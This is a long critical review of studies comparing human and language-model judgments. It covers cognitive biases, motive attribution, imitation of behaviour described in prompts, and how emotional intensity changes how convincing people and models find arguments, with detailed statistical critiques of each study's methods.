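Models seem to tend to get the direction of an effect right more easily than its size or the conditions under which it appears. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, cite a project in which Ziyan Cui and colleagues repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with models in place of people. The models often magnified the effects. They also reproduced main effects, such as "angry wording lowers trust", more reliably than interactions, where an effect depends on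 certain conditions, such as "angry wording lowers trust, but only from strangers".

### The same verdict for different reasons

Wu and Dreher's own experiment uses a story in which a hospital physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or tells the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper. People in an earlier study had rated Bauer's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models, 200 times for each version of the story, each time asking the model to answer as a person of a given age and gender.

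Most of the models broadly agreed with people about Bauer's character. They rated disclosure above silence, and usually rated a report to the hospital or the regulator highest. Each model's average ratings of the four versions correlated at 0.90 or more with those of one group of 125 people. But with only four averages, a correlation can be high by luck or despite an important difference. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and the leak to the newspaper almost the same.

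The ratings of motives differed much more. The table shows how far ratings rose or fell when Bauer disclosed the fraud in any way instead of staying silent.

| Rating of Dr Bauer | People | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
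| Hostility to the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought that a whistleblower acted from duty and suspected some hostility, but they saw no more wish to help than in someone who kept quiet. Every model attributed a stronger wish to help to the whistleblower, and none attributed as much added hostility as people did. People who attributed more hostility to Bauer rated Bauer's character lower, but this link was significantly weaker or absent in four of the five models.

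The study does not show how people or models reached their verdicts. Both rated motives and character together, so a motive may be an afterthought rather than the basis of a judgment. Many of the models' ratings were also at the top of the scale, which makes links between ratings harder to detect. And because there is no correct rating of Dr Bauer, the results show how closely the models resemble people, not whether they are biased. Still, they show that a model can reach the same verdict as people while describing the person it judges differently. A psychologist who used these models to study why people distrust whistleblowers would have missed much of the distrust.

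### Looking inside the models

Ratings and explanations are still only outputs. To find out what happens inside a model, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, combined a benchmark with measurements and changes of the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes a text. The benchmark, which appeared in April 2026, sorts biases into four families:

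- Judgment biases, such as anchoring.
- Information-processing biases, in which the form of the information matters, such as the order of two products.
- Social biases, such as filling gaps in a story with stereotypes.
- Response biases, such as picking the first option in a list.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on CogBias. All three chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance. When they chose between two items, 30% to 66% of their choices depended on the order. Triggers such as anchors moved their estimates by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. The models correctly answered that one cannot tell on 83% to 91% of ambiguous questions about people from different groups. These figures measure how far the models departed from a correct or neutral answer, but not how far people would,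 so a high score on CogBias does not show that a bias is human-like.

Instructions intended to reduce bias made the models' answers to opinion questions depend much less on the position of an option, but slightly lowered accuracy on the judgment tests.

Huang and colleagues made the internal measurements with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations which of two kinds of prompt it has received. Their first probes were over 99% accurate, but only because one kind of prompt contained an extra instruction to think carefully. They then gave both kinds an instruction of the same form, one encouraging the model to rely on a mental shortcut, such as judging by similar past cases, and the other warning against it. The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the models encode biases as directions in their activations.

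The evidence does not support a conclusion this strong. The probes learned to recognize the instruction, not whether the answer that followed was biased, so they could score high just by telling "reliable" from "not reliable" in the prompt. Probes trained on one model also did no better than chance on the other, so they did not find a representation of bias that the two models share.

Steering is a more direct test, because researchers change the activations and observe what the model does. Huang and colleagues took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt and subtracted it from Llama's and Qwen's activations. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. Llama's scores on a set of other benchmarks barely fell, but Qwen's fell by 19 percentage points when they steered it against judgment biases, which suggests that the change disrupted much more than the bias.

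In the control experiments, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions capture something broad about bias. A simpler explanation is that almost any disturbance makes a model less likely to give its habitual answers. The experiment shows that changing a model internally can weaken these biases, but it gives little evidence about what causes them and none about whether they have the same cause in people.

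### Where the biases come from

Developers first pretrain a model to predict large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and often on people's ratings of its answers. Biases could enter at either stage, or later through the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways that human text could produce their results. A model may copy the faulty inferences that people have written down. Or it may learn to rely on believability because most statements in its training text are believable, so doing this helps it predict what comes next. People may rely on their beliefs for a similar reason, since they mostly reason about familiar situations. If so, models and people would have the bias for partly the same reason, even though the models didn't copy it from people.

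Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times with different random settings. They measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instruction data, and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same tendency. Pretraining seems to matter more, but OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the text they learned from may not fully explain the result.

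The omission bias appears to have another origin, the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version that was only pretrained did not, nor did Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, blames attempts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. For example, people may have rewarded cautious answers without wanting a model that prefers inaction in every dilemma.

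These results are compatible because Itzhak and colleagues compared whole profiles of biases after instruction training, while Cheung and colleagues looked at two biases in moral advice. Fine-tuning can add or strengthen a particular bias without erasing the profile left by pretraining. Some of OLMo's biases weakened or reversed during fine-tuning, while T5's grew. Bias in models probably has no single origin, and a bias towards or against emotional arguments could come from either pretraining or fine-tuning.

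### Imitation of behaviour in the prompt

A model may also pick up a bias from what it has just read. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* with four studies of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, running each model 100 separate times in each condition.

In the first, the prompt described two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one, and said that people prefer one of them, for instance that they would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery with an equal chance of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount of one currency. When the sure amount was also 10 units, so that following the crowd cost nothing, the models took it in the popular currency but not in the other in 37.5% of runs. When it was only 5, half of what the lottery was worth, they still did so in 17% of runs.

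A model might reasonably assume that people have a good reason for liking Tenits. The second study was meant to rule out this explanation. In its examples, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the currencies equally would. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every run that people liked them better. Yechiam and Tarabeih regard this as illogical, but the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently". A human reader might well take that sentence and the examples as a hint that Tenits are popular. The studies had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would have drawn the same conclusion.

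The other two studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Its strength is measured by a number called λ (lambda). Someone with a λ of 2 minds losing $6 as much as they would enjoy winning $12. In the third study, the models read about a fictitious experiment on coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. The participants were either loss averse or keen to gamble. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after it read about the loss-averse participants and about 0.93 after it read about the gamblers, while GPT-4o's was about 1.24 and 1.07. The results were almost the same whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43, although a small sample is a much poorer guide to what people do.

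In the last study, the models read the abstract of one of three scientific papers that combined earlier research on loss aversion. The papers describe loss aversion as a bias but disagree about its strength. GPT-4o's own λ varied with the paper it read, from 1.79 after a paper that put the human figure at 1.96 to 1.04 after one that put it at 1.07. It was 1.09 without a paper. Qwen's λ varied in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. When GPT-4o read whole papers instead of abstracts, its λ still ranged from 1.08 to 1.52.

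Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on a bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since models imitate the behaviour it warns against. Their prompt weakens this conclusion because it told the models to answer using only the information provided, which was about what people do. A model that then behaved like the people in the paper may have been following instructions. The third study did not have this problem, so it is better evidence that a description of behaviour is enough to change a model's choices.

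The effect also depends on how the model is asked. In a follow-up, GPT-4o answered all the lotteries together rather than one at a time, and the participants' behaviour influenced it only when the possible win and loss were equal, so that imitation cost nothing.

Imitation may also explain some reactions to emotional arguments. These arguments often report how others feel, as when a speaker says that the whole town is furious. A model that sides with the speaker may be copying the town's reaction rather than responding to the emotional wording. Instructions could have a similar effect. One of Chen and Eger's prompts includes a sample answer that praises empathy, and if models copy what they read, that answer alone might make them favour emotional arguments.

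### Whether "bias" is the right word

Some critics think the word "bias" implies too much human psychology. Someone who hears that a model is "loss averse" may imagine that it dreads losing money, and expect it to behave like an anxious investor in other situations. Psychologists often explain human biases as results of limited memory and time, or as shortcuts that helped our ancestors. Huang and colleagues concede that models have no minds or intentions, and that statistical patterns in text differ fundamentally from such shortcuts.

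A model can also fail a problem written for people for causes unrelated to its reasoning. Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 41.7% of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's runs. In the Linda problem, which asks whether a woman is more likely to be a bank clerk or a bank clerk who is also a feminist, it responded with criticism of gender stereotypes instead of an answer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi defend the use of human tests on the grounds that they suit systems built to produce human-like language. That is a fair defence of using the tests, but it doesn't show that a wrong answer from a model means the same thing as a wrong answer from a person.

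The more persuasive reply defines bias by behaviour. Huang and colleagues define a bias in a model as a systematic, reproducible departure from a correct answer, and they use psychological terms only for patterns of behaviour that resemble human ones. On this definition, researchers can test for an anchoring bias by changing an irrelevant number and checking whether the model's estimate changes, without deciding whether the model has a mind. In practice, if an irrelevant number makes a patient's risk estimate too high, the harm to the patient is the same whether the cause was a statistical pattern or a mental shortcut.

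This reply works for the direction, size and conditions of a bias, which are observable from outside, but not for the reasons behind it. Anyone who assumes that a model is biased for the same reasons as people will also expect remedies that work on people to work on the model. The judgment tests in CogBias show that these remedies may fail, so each one needs to be tested on models.

A model has an emotional bias if the emotional content of a text biases its judgment, whether or not the model feels pity for the orphans the text describes.

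## How emotional intensity changes the judgments of people and of eleven models

In 2025, Chen and Eger rewrote English and German arguments to vary their emotion, and had people and eleven language models make the same comparisons. They concluded that emotion leaves most judgments unchanged, that when it does change them it helps the argument more often than it hurts it, and that models generally resemble people in both respects.

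### Four comparisons per item

Each item in the experiment starts with two arguments that take the same side on the same topic, one likely to move readers and one not. Take the speeches on stolen pets, with Jo Gideon's as the emotional argument and Anna Firth's as the plain one. GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, writes a toned-down version of Gideon's argument and an emotional version of Firth's. Readers then make four comparisons:

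1. Gideon's original with Firth's original.
2. The toned-down Gideon with Firth's original.
3. Gideon's original with the emotional Firth.
4. The toned-down Gideon with the emotional Firth.

The first comparison is the anchor. In each of the others, Gideon's side is less emotional relative to Firth's than it is in the anchor. If emotion makes arguments more convincing, Gideon's side should lose support.

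Chen and Eger never asked readers to compare Gideon's speech with its own toned-down version, because readers who see two versions side by side may answer according to their general opinion of emotional language. This precaution may not have worked completely, since each reader saw all four comparisons of an item in one batch of 20 and could have noticed the arguments repeating.

The experiment had 50 items from each of five sources:

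- UK parliamentary debates on five bills about animals and parental leave.
- UK parliamentary debates on wars, refugees and migration.
- German parliamentary debates on the same subjects.
- An English online debate portal.
- Short German arguments for factual statements, from the collection that Greschner and Klinger used.

This makes 250 items and 1,000 comparisons. Five people judged each comparison. Some were students, and the rest were paid online workers who were native speakers. Chen and Eger discarded the answers of 38% of the online workers because these workers had failed at least two of three attention checks.

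### Checks on the rewrites

GPT-4o rephrased each argument with or without emotion, under instructions to keep its stance and roughly its style and length. A classifier, also built on GPT-4o, then checked whether the result was emotional. If the result did not match the version requested, GPT-4o tried again, up to five times.

To check whether rewriting had preserved the meaning, Chen and Eger had three people compare each of 50 rewrites with its original on a five-point scale. The average score was 4.5, between "same claims, minor content differences" and "identical content, different style/tone".

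To check how emotional each version was, they asked the readers in the main experiment which argument in each comparison evoked stronger emotions in them. A version's score is the share of its comparisons in which readers found it more emotional, minus the share in which they found it less emotional. Scores range from −1 to 1. The table gives the difference in score between each original and its rewrite.

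| Source | Fall after removing emotion | Rise after adding emotion |
|---|---|---|
| UK debates on animals and parental leave | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| UK debates on wars and refugees | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| German debates on wars and refugees | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| English online debates | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| German factual arguments | 0.08 | 0.68 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, and Chen and Eger conclude that GPT-4o changed the emotion as intended. But it barely lowered the emotion of the factual arguments and did little better with the online debates, perhaps because the originals had little emotion to remove. In these two sources, a toned-down argument that remains as convincing as before is therefore weak evidence about the effect of emotion. The results depend mostly on the arguments to which GPT-4o added emotion.

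### The three rates

Chen and Eger compared each reader's answer to the anchor with the reader's answers to the other three comparisons of the item. A comparison is consistent if the ranking is the same as in the anchor. It is positive if the side that became less emotional lost ground, for example from "more convincing" to "equally convincing". It is negative if that side gained ground. The share of comparisons in each category, averaged over all items, is the consistency, positivity or negativity rate:

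rate = (1/n) × the sum over all items of (comparisons in the category / 3)

Here n is the number of items. Suppose a reader finds Gideon's original argument more convincing than Firth's. When Gideon's argument is toned down, the reader prefers Firth's, so the comparison counts as positive. When Firth's is made more emotional instead, the reader still prefers Gideon's, so the comparison is consistent. When both arguments are changed, the reader finds them equally convincing, which also counts as positive. For this item the consistency rate is 1/3, the positivity rate 2/3 and the negativity rate 0. If all three comparisons of a second item are consistent, the rates over both items are 67%, 33% and 0%.

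### How people responded

In all five sources, readers' rankings stayed the same more often than not, with consistency rates between about 54% and 62%. When rankings changed, the direction depended on the source. In the three sets of parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, with a positivity rate on average 8 percentage points higher than the negativity rate. In the online debates, both rates were about 18%. In the German factual arguments, emotion hurt more often, with a negativity rate of 30% and a positivity rate of 14%.

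Chen and Eger suggest that emotion matters less, or even does harm, on factual topics because these call for evidence. In one of their examples, about whether sharks can get cancer, GPT-4o's emotional version calls sharks majestic and often misunderstood creatures, which doesn't help answer the question.

The parliamentary average seems to hide large differences between subjects. In the UK debates on wars and refugees, the consistency rate was 56% and the positivity rate 25%. The three rates add up to 100%, so the negativity rate must have been about 19%, 6 points below the positivity rate. In the German debates on the same subjects, the consistency rate was 60% and the positivity rate 20%, so the negativity rate was also about 20% and positivity had almost no lead. For the average lead to be 8 points, the lead in the debates on animals and parental leave must have been around 18 points.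 These figures are rounded, but they suggest that much of the positive effect comes from those debates.

If we count all five sources equally, emotion helps only slightly more often than it hurts, with an average lead of less than 2 points. The negative result for factual arguments cancels most of the positive result for parliamentary debates.

### How the models responded

The eleven models came from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and ranged in size from Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to large models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Their consistency rates ranged from about 48% to 68%, and their positivity and negativity rates from about 10% to 36%. Only three of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, had consistency rates of 50% or less. Qwen2.5-7B was also the only model for which emotion hurt more often than it helped.

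These figures are averages over three prompts. Most models had similar rates with each prompt, but Qwen2.5-0.5B and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. With one prompt, emotion hurt more often than it helped for these two models. That prompt's sample answer praises statistics and says that the other argument contains logical fallacies. Chen and Eger think the mention of fallacies may have led the models to treat emotion as a fallacy.

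This is plausible, since Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that models imitate what they have just read. But the sample answer about statistics also chooses Argument 2, while the one about empathy chooses Argument 1, so a weak model may copy only the choice, not the reason. Chen and Eger could separate the two explanations with a sample answer that praises statistics but chooses Argument 1.

### Changes that emotion did not cause

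Nobody in the experiment judged the same pair twice, so we don't know how often readers would have changed their answers with the texts unchanged. People who find two arguments about equally good may choose one the first time and the other the second. Such changes would count as positive or negative even though emotion didn't cause them.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose a reader answers every comparison at random. The reader prefers Gideon's side with probability 0.5, finds the sides equal with probability 0.1 and prefers Firth's side with probability 0.4, whatever the versions. The rates would be:

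- Consistency: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.42.
- Positivity: 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.29.
- Negativity: 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.1) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.29.

So 58% of the comparisons would differ from the anchor even though emotion has no effect. The positivity and negativity rates would be equal whatever the probabilities are, because when both answers come from the same probabilities, "Gideon, then Firth" is as likely as "Firth, then Gideon".

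Real readers were only moderately more consistent than this. If readers had a firm opinion that emotion never changed on 28% of the comparisons, and answered the rest at random with the probabilities above, their consistency rate would be 58% and each of the other rates 21%. These rates are close to those for the German parliamentary debates. The debate readers' rates alone therefore do not show that emotion influenced them, although the similarity doesn't mean that they answered at random.

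The difference between the positivity and negativity rates is more informative, because noise alone doesn't produce a difference on average. Suppose that lowering the emotion of Gideon's side reduces its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.42 and increases Firth's from 0.4 to 0.48. The positivity rate then rises to about 34% and the negativity rate falls to 25%, a difference of about 9 points, while the consistency rate falls only from 42% to 41%.

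The difference can still mislead, because the side a reader prefers in the anchor can only keep its lead or lose it. If the reader prefers Gideon, the later comparisons can only be consistent or positive, and if the reader prefers Firth, they can only be consistent or negative. Suppose that readers firmly prefer the plain argument in every anchor, and that adding emotion to it weakens it in some items and strengthens it in just as many. The losses may change the ranking but the gains cannot, so the negativity rate will be higher even though the effects are balanced. This could explain part of the result for factual arguments if readers there tended to prefer the plainer argument from the start. The share of anchors that each side won would show how serious the problem is.

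The consistency rate is also a poor measure of how many judgments emotion affects. A reader whose preference for Gideon weakens from strong to slight still counts as consistent, while noise makes readers who ignore emotion look inconsistent. A consistency rate of 58% therefore does not mean that emotion affected the other 42% of judgments, or that it had no effect on the 58%.

### Whether the models mirror people

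Chen and Eger call people and models similar because both are consistent in more than half of the comparisons and because, for both, emotion helps an argument more often than it hurts it.

We can learn little from the first fact, because very different ways of judging can produce the same consistency rate. A judge who always answers "equal" is consistent all the time, and so is one who always picks the first argument, provided that the same side always comes first. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair, and never answers "equal", is consistent half the time.

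The rates for people and models also measure slightly different things. The rates for people average over individual readers, each of whom answered once, while a model's answer is the majority of five runs, which removes some of the noise. For example, a judge who picks Gideon's side with probability 0.8 and Firth's side otherwise gives the same answer to the same pair twice 68% of the time. If each answer is instead the majority of five, the figure rises to 89%. A model with the same consistency rate as people may therefore be less consistent than they are when it answers only once.

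The second fact would be better evidence if we could compare it source by source, but Chen and Eger give separate rates for each source only for people and pool the models' rates over all five. People showed a distinctive pattern in this experiment, in which emotion helped in parliamentary debates, made no difference overall in online debates and hurt in factual arguments. A model that favoured emotional language everywhere would also have a positive lead in the pooled results, even though it would differ from people on factual arguments. The pooled rates of ten models lean in the same direction as people's, but people's pooled lead is so small that this is not a demanding test.

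The ten models' results are also not ten independent confirmations, because the models all judged the same texts and GPT-4o wrote all the rewrites. A peculiarity of those texts could affect every model in the same way.

The available rates are therefore compatible with an aggregate match between models and people, but also with models that respond to emotion differently from people in every source. Separate rates for each source would resolve much of this uncertainty. Researchers could also easily measure the noise by sending a model the same pair twice, as Lukassen and colleagues did. Even if the aggregate rates matched perfectly, models and people might not agree about particular arguments, and Chen and Eger report that they mostly do not.

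### What else the rewriting changed

The experiment assumes that a rewritten argument differs from its original only in emotion. Two of Chen and Eger's own examples suggest otherwise.

The first, presented as a case in which emotion makes an argument more convincing, is from a parliamentary debate on Ukrainian refugees. The emotional original mentions a tidal wave of solidarity and says that a Ukrainian association in Britain has received millions in donations. The toned-down version changes the millions to "financial contributions" and cuts the text from 136 words to 70. A reader who prefers the original may be responding to its emotion, the mention of millions or its greater length.

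Length could well matter. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, measured nine features of posts and replies on an online forum and found that the length of the reply had the strongest positive link with persuasion for both people and models.

In the shark example, which illustrates a negative effect, the plain original includes the statement that scientists have already found cancer in sharks. GPT-4o left out this finding when it added emotion, although it is the best possible evidence that sharks can get cancer. Readers therefore had good reason to find the new version less convincing, whatever they thought of its tone.

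Two examples don't show how common such losses are, and the average similarity score of 4.5 suggests that most are small. But even a small loss may change how a reader ranks two arguments that seem almost equally good. The effects Chen and Eger measured are also small, so a modest number of damaged rewrites could produce them.

GPT-4o may also have added a particular kind of emotion. In the emotional version of the second speech on Ukraine, a government scheme becomes "heartening" and the British people's generosity "extraordinary". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when people revised argumentative essays, the density of words in each emotional category typically changed by less than 5%. When language models revised them, emotional language increased, with slightly more words expressing positivity and trust. If GPT-4o has the same tendency, the experiment's results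 may apply more to warm, optimistic language than to anger or fear. This matters because different emotions seem to have opposite effects on convincingness, as in Chen and colleagues' study of fallacies, and these effects can cancel out when an experiment measures only the strength of emotion.

Another concern is that GPT-4o helped to select the original arguments from parliamentary debates, rewrote all the arguments, checked its own rewrites and then served as one of the eleven judges. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that model judges unfairly favour their own output. This preference may extend to any text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words the model can easily predict.

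The design partly protects against any preference GPT-4o has for its own writing. Such a preference would lead it to favour the toned-down Gideon over Firth's original, which counts as negative, and the emotional Firth over Gideon's original, which counts as positive. In the last comparison GPT-4o wrote both texts, so the preference should make little difference. The preference would therefore make GPT-4o's judgments less consistent without making emotion look helpful or harmful, as long as it is equally strong for both kinds of rewrite. It might not be, because adding emotion gives GPT-4o more room for its own phrases than removing emotion does.

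Separate results for the last comparison would be a useful check on the other two, which each compare a rewritten text with an original. Like the fallacy study, the experiment also lacks a control group of texts rephrased without a change in emotion.

### Emotional tone in campaign speeches

Rewriting an argument changes more than its emotion, so conclusions drawn from rewritten arguments may not hold for arguments as politicians made them. In *Predicting Convincingness in Political Speech* (WASSA workshop, 2026), Verma, Marreddy and Mehler examined 1,056 speeches by the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the 2020 US election. They hypothesized that positive arguments are more convincing than neutral or negative ones.

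Verma and colleagues used a small language model, RoBERTa, instead of people to judge the speeches. They trained it on pairs of evidence statements already marked to show which was more convincing, and it picked the more convincing statement in 78% of test pairs. They then had it compare every Democratic argument on a topic with every Republican argument on the same topic, and calculated how often each argument won. A second model gave each argument a single emotional label, such as gratitude, fear or "neutral".

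Verma and colleagues conclude that positive emotions are more strongly associated with persuasive strength, and that negative ones have a weaker but noticeable influence on some topics. Their results give this little support. The second model labelled 56.5% of the arguments neutral. Admiration, approval, gratitude and optimism were the next most common labels, but that doesn't show that they made arguments persuasive. Anger had a win rate of 97.3%, but only two arguments had that label. Arguments with fear, disapproval or annoyance also did well. The emotions they list as positive and persuasive include curiosity and surprise, which are not clearly positive.

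The topic of an argument also makes the results hard to interpret. Democratic arguments about the white supremacist violence in Charlottesville won 98% of their comparisons. Verma and colleagues emphasize the fear and sadness in these arguments, but 83% of the statements on this topic were neutral, so emotion can hardly explain why the arguments won so often. The tests of statistical significance compared the parties, not the emotions.

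Even a clear result would show only what RoBERTa learned from the evidence statements, which may not be what persuaded voters. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their study is purely computational and that validating it would require human judgments. Its arguments are more realistic than those in Chen and Eger's experiment, but the study did not vary their emotion or ask readers whether they were convincing.

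### Newer models

The eleven models in the 2025 experiment all date from 2024 or earlier, and by late 2026 far more capable ones have replaced them. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Chen and Eger tested two of them in 2026, but on whether emotional appeals are justified rather than convincing. Two other studies from 2026 are more relevant.

The forum study by Chen and colleagues used ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The poster publicly marks any reply that succeeds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that succeeded and one that did not. They had eight models, including GPT-5.5, play the poster and judge whether each reply changed their view. They used another model, GPT-5.1, to record which of Aristotle's three means of persuasion each reply used.

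Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.67% of the posters, but the models accepted only 24.34% of them on average. The researchers conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals. However, only 1.0% of the replies, or about 60, relied on emotion alone, and the models accepted replies more often than the posters did when emotion was combined with other appeals. Replies that combined emotion with the writer's credibility persuaded 42.86% of the posters, and the models accepted 49.08% of them. For replies that also used logical argument, the figures were 57.08% and 65.93%. The models may have rejected the purely emotional replies because they lacked an argument, rather than because they were emotional. As with the campaign speeches, nobody varied the emotion while keeping the rest of the text the same, so the replies may also differ in other ways.

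The models' answers also depended heavily on their role. When they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, they accepted fewer replies of every kind. Acceptance fell by about 14 to 26 percentage points, while the gap between people and models on purely emotional replies was 17 points. A researcher who compares people with models given only one prompt could therefore mistake an effect of the role for a difference in how people and models respond to emotion.

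Saim and Jiang's *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the emotion in moral situations rather than in arguments. Saim and Jiang used GPT-5.1 to add a feeling to descriptions such as "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter". In one version the narrator feels joy, and in the other remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

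The weaker models reacted most. On 4,678 situations about which people tend to disagree, Qwen-3-8B raised its rating by an average of 1.21 points for positive emotions and lowered it by 1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only +0.12 and −0.24, and Gemini-3-Flash's by −0.12 and −0.17. GPT-5.1's changes had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so its ratings of individual situations moved up or down by more than these small averages, though some of this movement may again be noise. Although remorse is a negative emotion, it tended to make an action more acceptable across the models, presumably because it suggests that the narrator sees the problem.

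Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without emotion, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' tendency to reward positive emotions and punish negative ones. But the four disagreed, with negative emotions lowering one person's average rating by 0.26 points and raising another's by 0.85. Four people are too few to establish how people in general respond, so the study's evidence that stronger models react less on average is better than its evidence that any model reacts more or less than people do.

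The results also don't transfer directly to emotional appeals. In these situations, the narrator feels the emotion, which may be informative about the act, whereas an emotional appeal tries to make the reader feel something. GPT-5.1 was also both the writer and one of the judges, as GPT-4o was in the earlier experiment.

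## Whether models agree with people about particular arguments

Two judges can give each answer as often as the other does and still agree no more than expected by chance. Suppose emotion leaves people's rankings unchanged in 58% of comparisons, helps in 24% and hurts in 18%, which is close to what readers did in some of the parliamentary debates. If a model picked its answers at random in the same proportions, without reading the arguments, it would agree with people on 0.58 × 0.58 + 0.24 × 0.24 + 0.18 × 0.18 of the comparisons, or about 43%. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa would be 0.

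Macro F1 is similarly low. The model answers "helps" in 24% of comparisons, and people do too in 24% of those, because they answer "helps" at that rate whatever the model answers. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.24. By the same reasoning, F1 is 0.58 for "unchanged" and 0.18 for "hurts", and the average of the three is exactly one third.

If a model ignores the items, its macro F1 should be at most one third, however often it gives each of the three answers, although luck may raise it a little in a small sample. If people give an answer with share p and the model gives it with share q, the model's F1 for that answer is 2pq / (p + q), which is never more than the average of p and q. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the three F1 scores add up to at most 1 and their average is at most one third. For example, a model that always answers "unchanged" has an F1 of 0.73 for that answer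 and zero for the others, so its macro F1 is 0.24.

### Item-level scores in the 2025 experiment

Chen and Eger scored their eleven models in two ways. The first score measures how well a model predicts people's ranking of two arguments, which is either that one is more convincing or that they are equally convincing. The second measures how well it predicts whether a change in emotional intensity left that ranking unchanged, helped the more emotional argument or hurt it. The table gives macro F1 for six of the models.

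| Model | Rankings, English | Rankings, German | Effect of emotion, English | Effect of emotion, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.486 | 0.443 | 0.411 | 0.447 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.417 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.392 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.398 | 0.357 | 0.398 | 0.410 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.367 | 0.288 | 0.407 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.308 | 0.284 | 0.342 | 0.344 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.309 | 0.343 |

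Across the eleven models, the scores range from 0.27 to 0.49 for rankings and from 0.31 to 0.45 for the effect of emotion. The paper's text gives the overall range as 0.32 to 0.49, but its table contains lower scores. Eleven of the 44 scores are below one third. Larger models generally score higher, and GPT-4o has the highest score in three of the table's four columns.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because Chen and Eger report only the best of three prompts for each model. On the roughly 300 German comparisons, a model that guessed would score a macro F1 of about one third on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If its guesses for the three prompts were unrelated, the best of the three scores would average about 0.36. The two smallest models in the table score 0.34 on the effect of emotion in German, which is no better than guessing, while GPT-4o's 0.447 is too high to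 be luck.

A score of 0.447 is still low. A model would be expected to reach it by labeling only 17% of the comparisons correctly without guessing and guessing the rest at random, using each label at its true frequency. Its kappa would also be 0.17. For GPT-4o's best score, 0.486 on English rankings, the share labeled without guessing would be 23%. Chen and Eger describe their results as ranging from random to slightly above random, which seems fair.

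They also write that models struggle with emotional effects in "individual judgments". Here "individual" refers to single comparisons, not single people, because the scores measure a model against the majority label for each comparison. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can predict what one reader will think.

Another weakness of the score for the effect of emotion is that it depends on which argument each judge ranked higher at the start. Suppose readers rank Jo Gideon's speech on stolen pets slightly above Anna Firth's, and a model ranks Firth's slightly above Gideon's. When GPT-4o tones down the emotion in Gideon's speech, both rate it lower. The readers now rank Firth's higher, so emotion counts as having helped Gideon's. The model already ranked Firth's higher, so its ranking doesn't change. The score counts this as a disagreement about the effect of emotion, even though emotion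 affected both judgments in the same way.

Readers and the model can also agree completely about the effect of emotion, according to this score, while never agreeing about which speech is better. This happens if readers prefer Gideon in every version and the model prefers Firth in every version, because neither preference changes. Comparing ratings of how much each argument gained or lost would avoid both problems, though people use rating scales in different ways.

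### How far the readers agreed with one another

The labels are unreliable because the readers often disagreed. All five gave the same answer about convincingness in only 10.2% of comparisons, ranging from 4.5% in the German parliamentary debates to 16% in the German factual arguments. In about 22% of comparisons, no answer had a majority.

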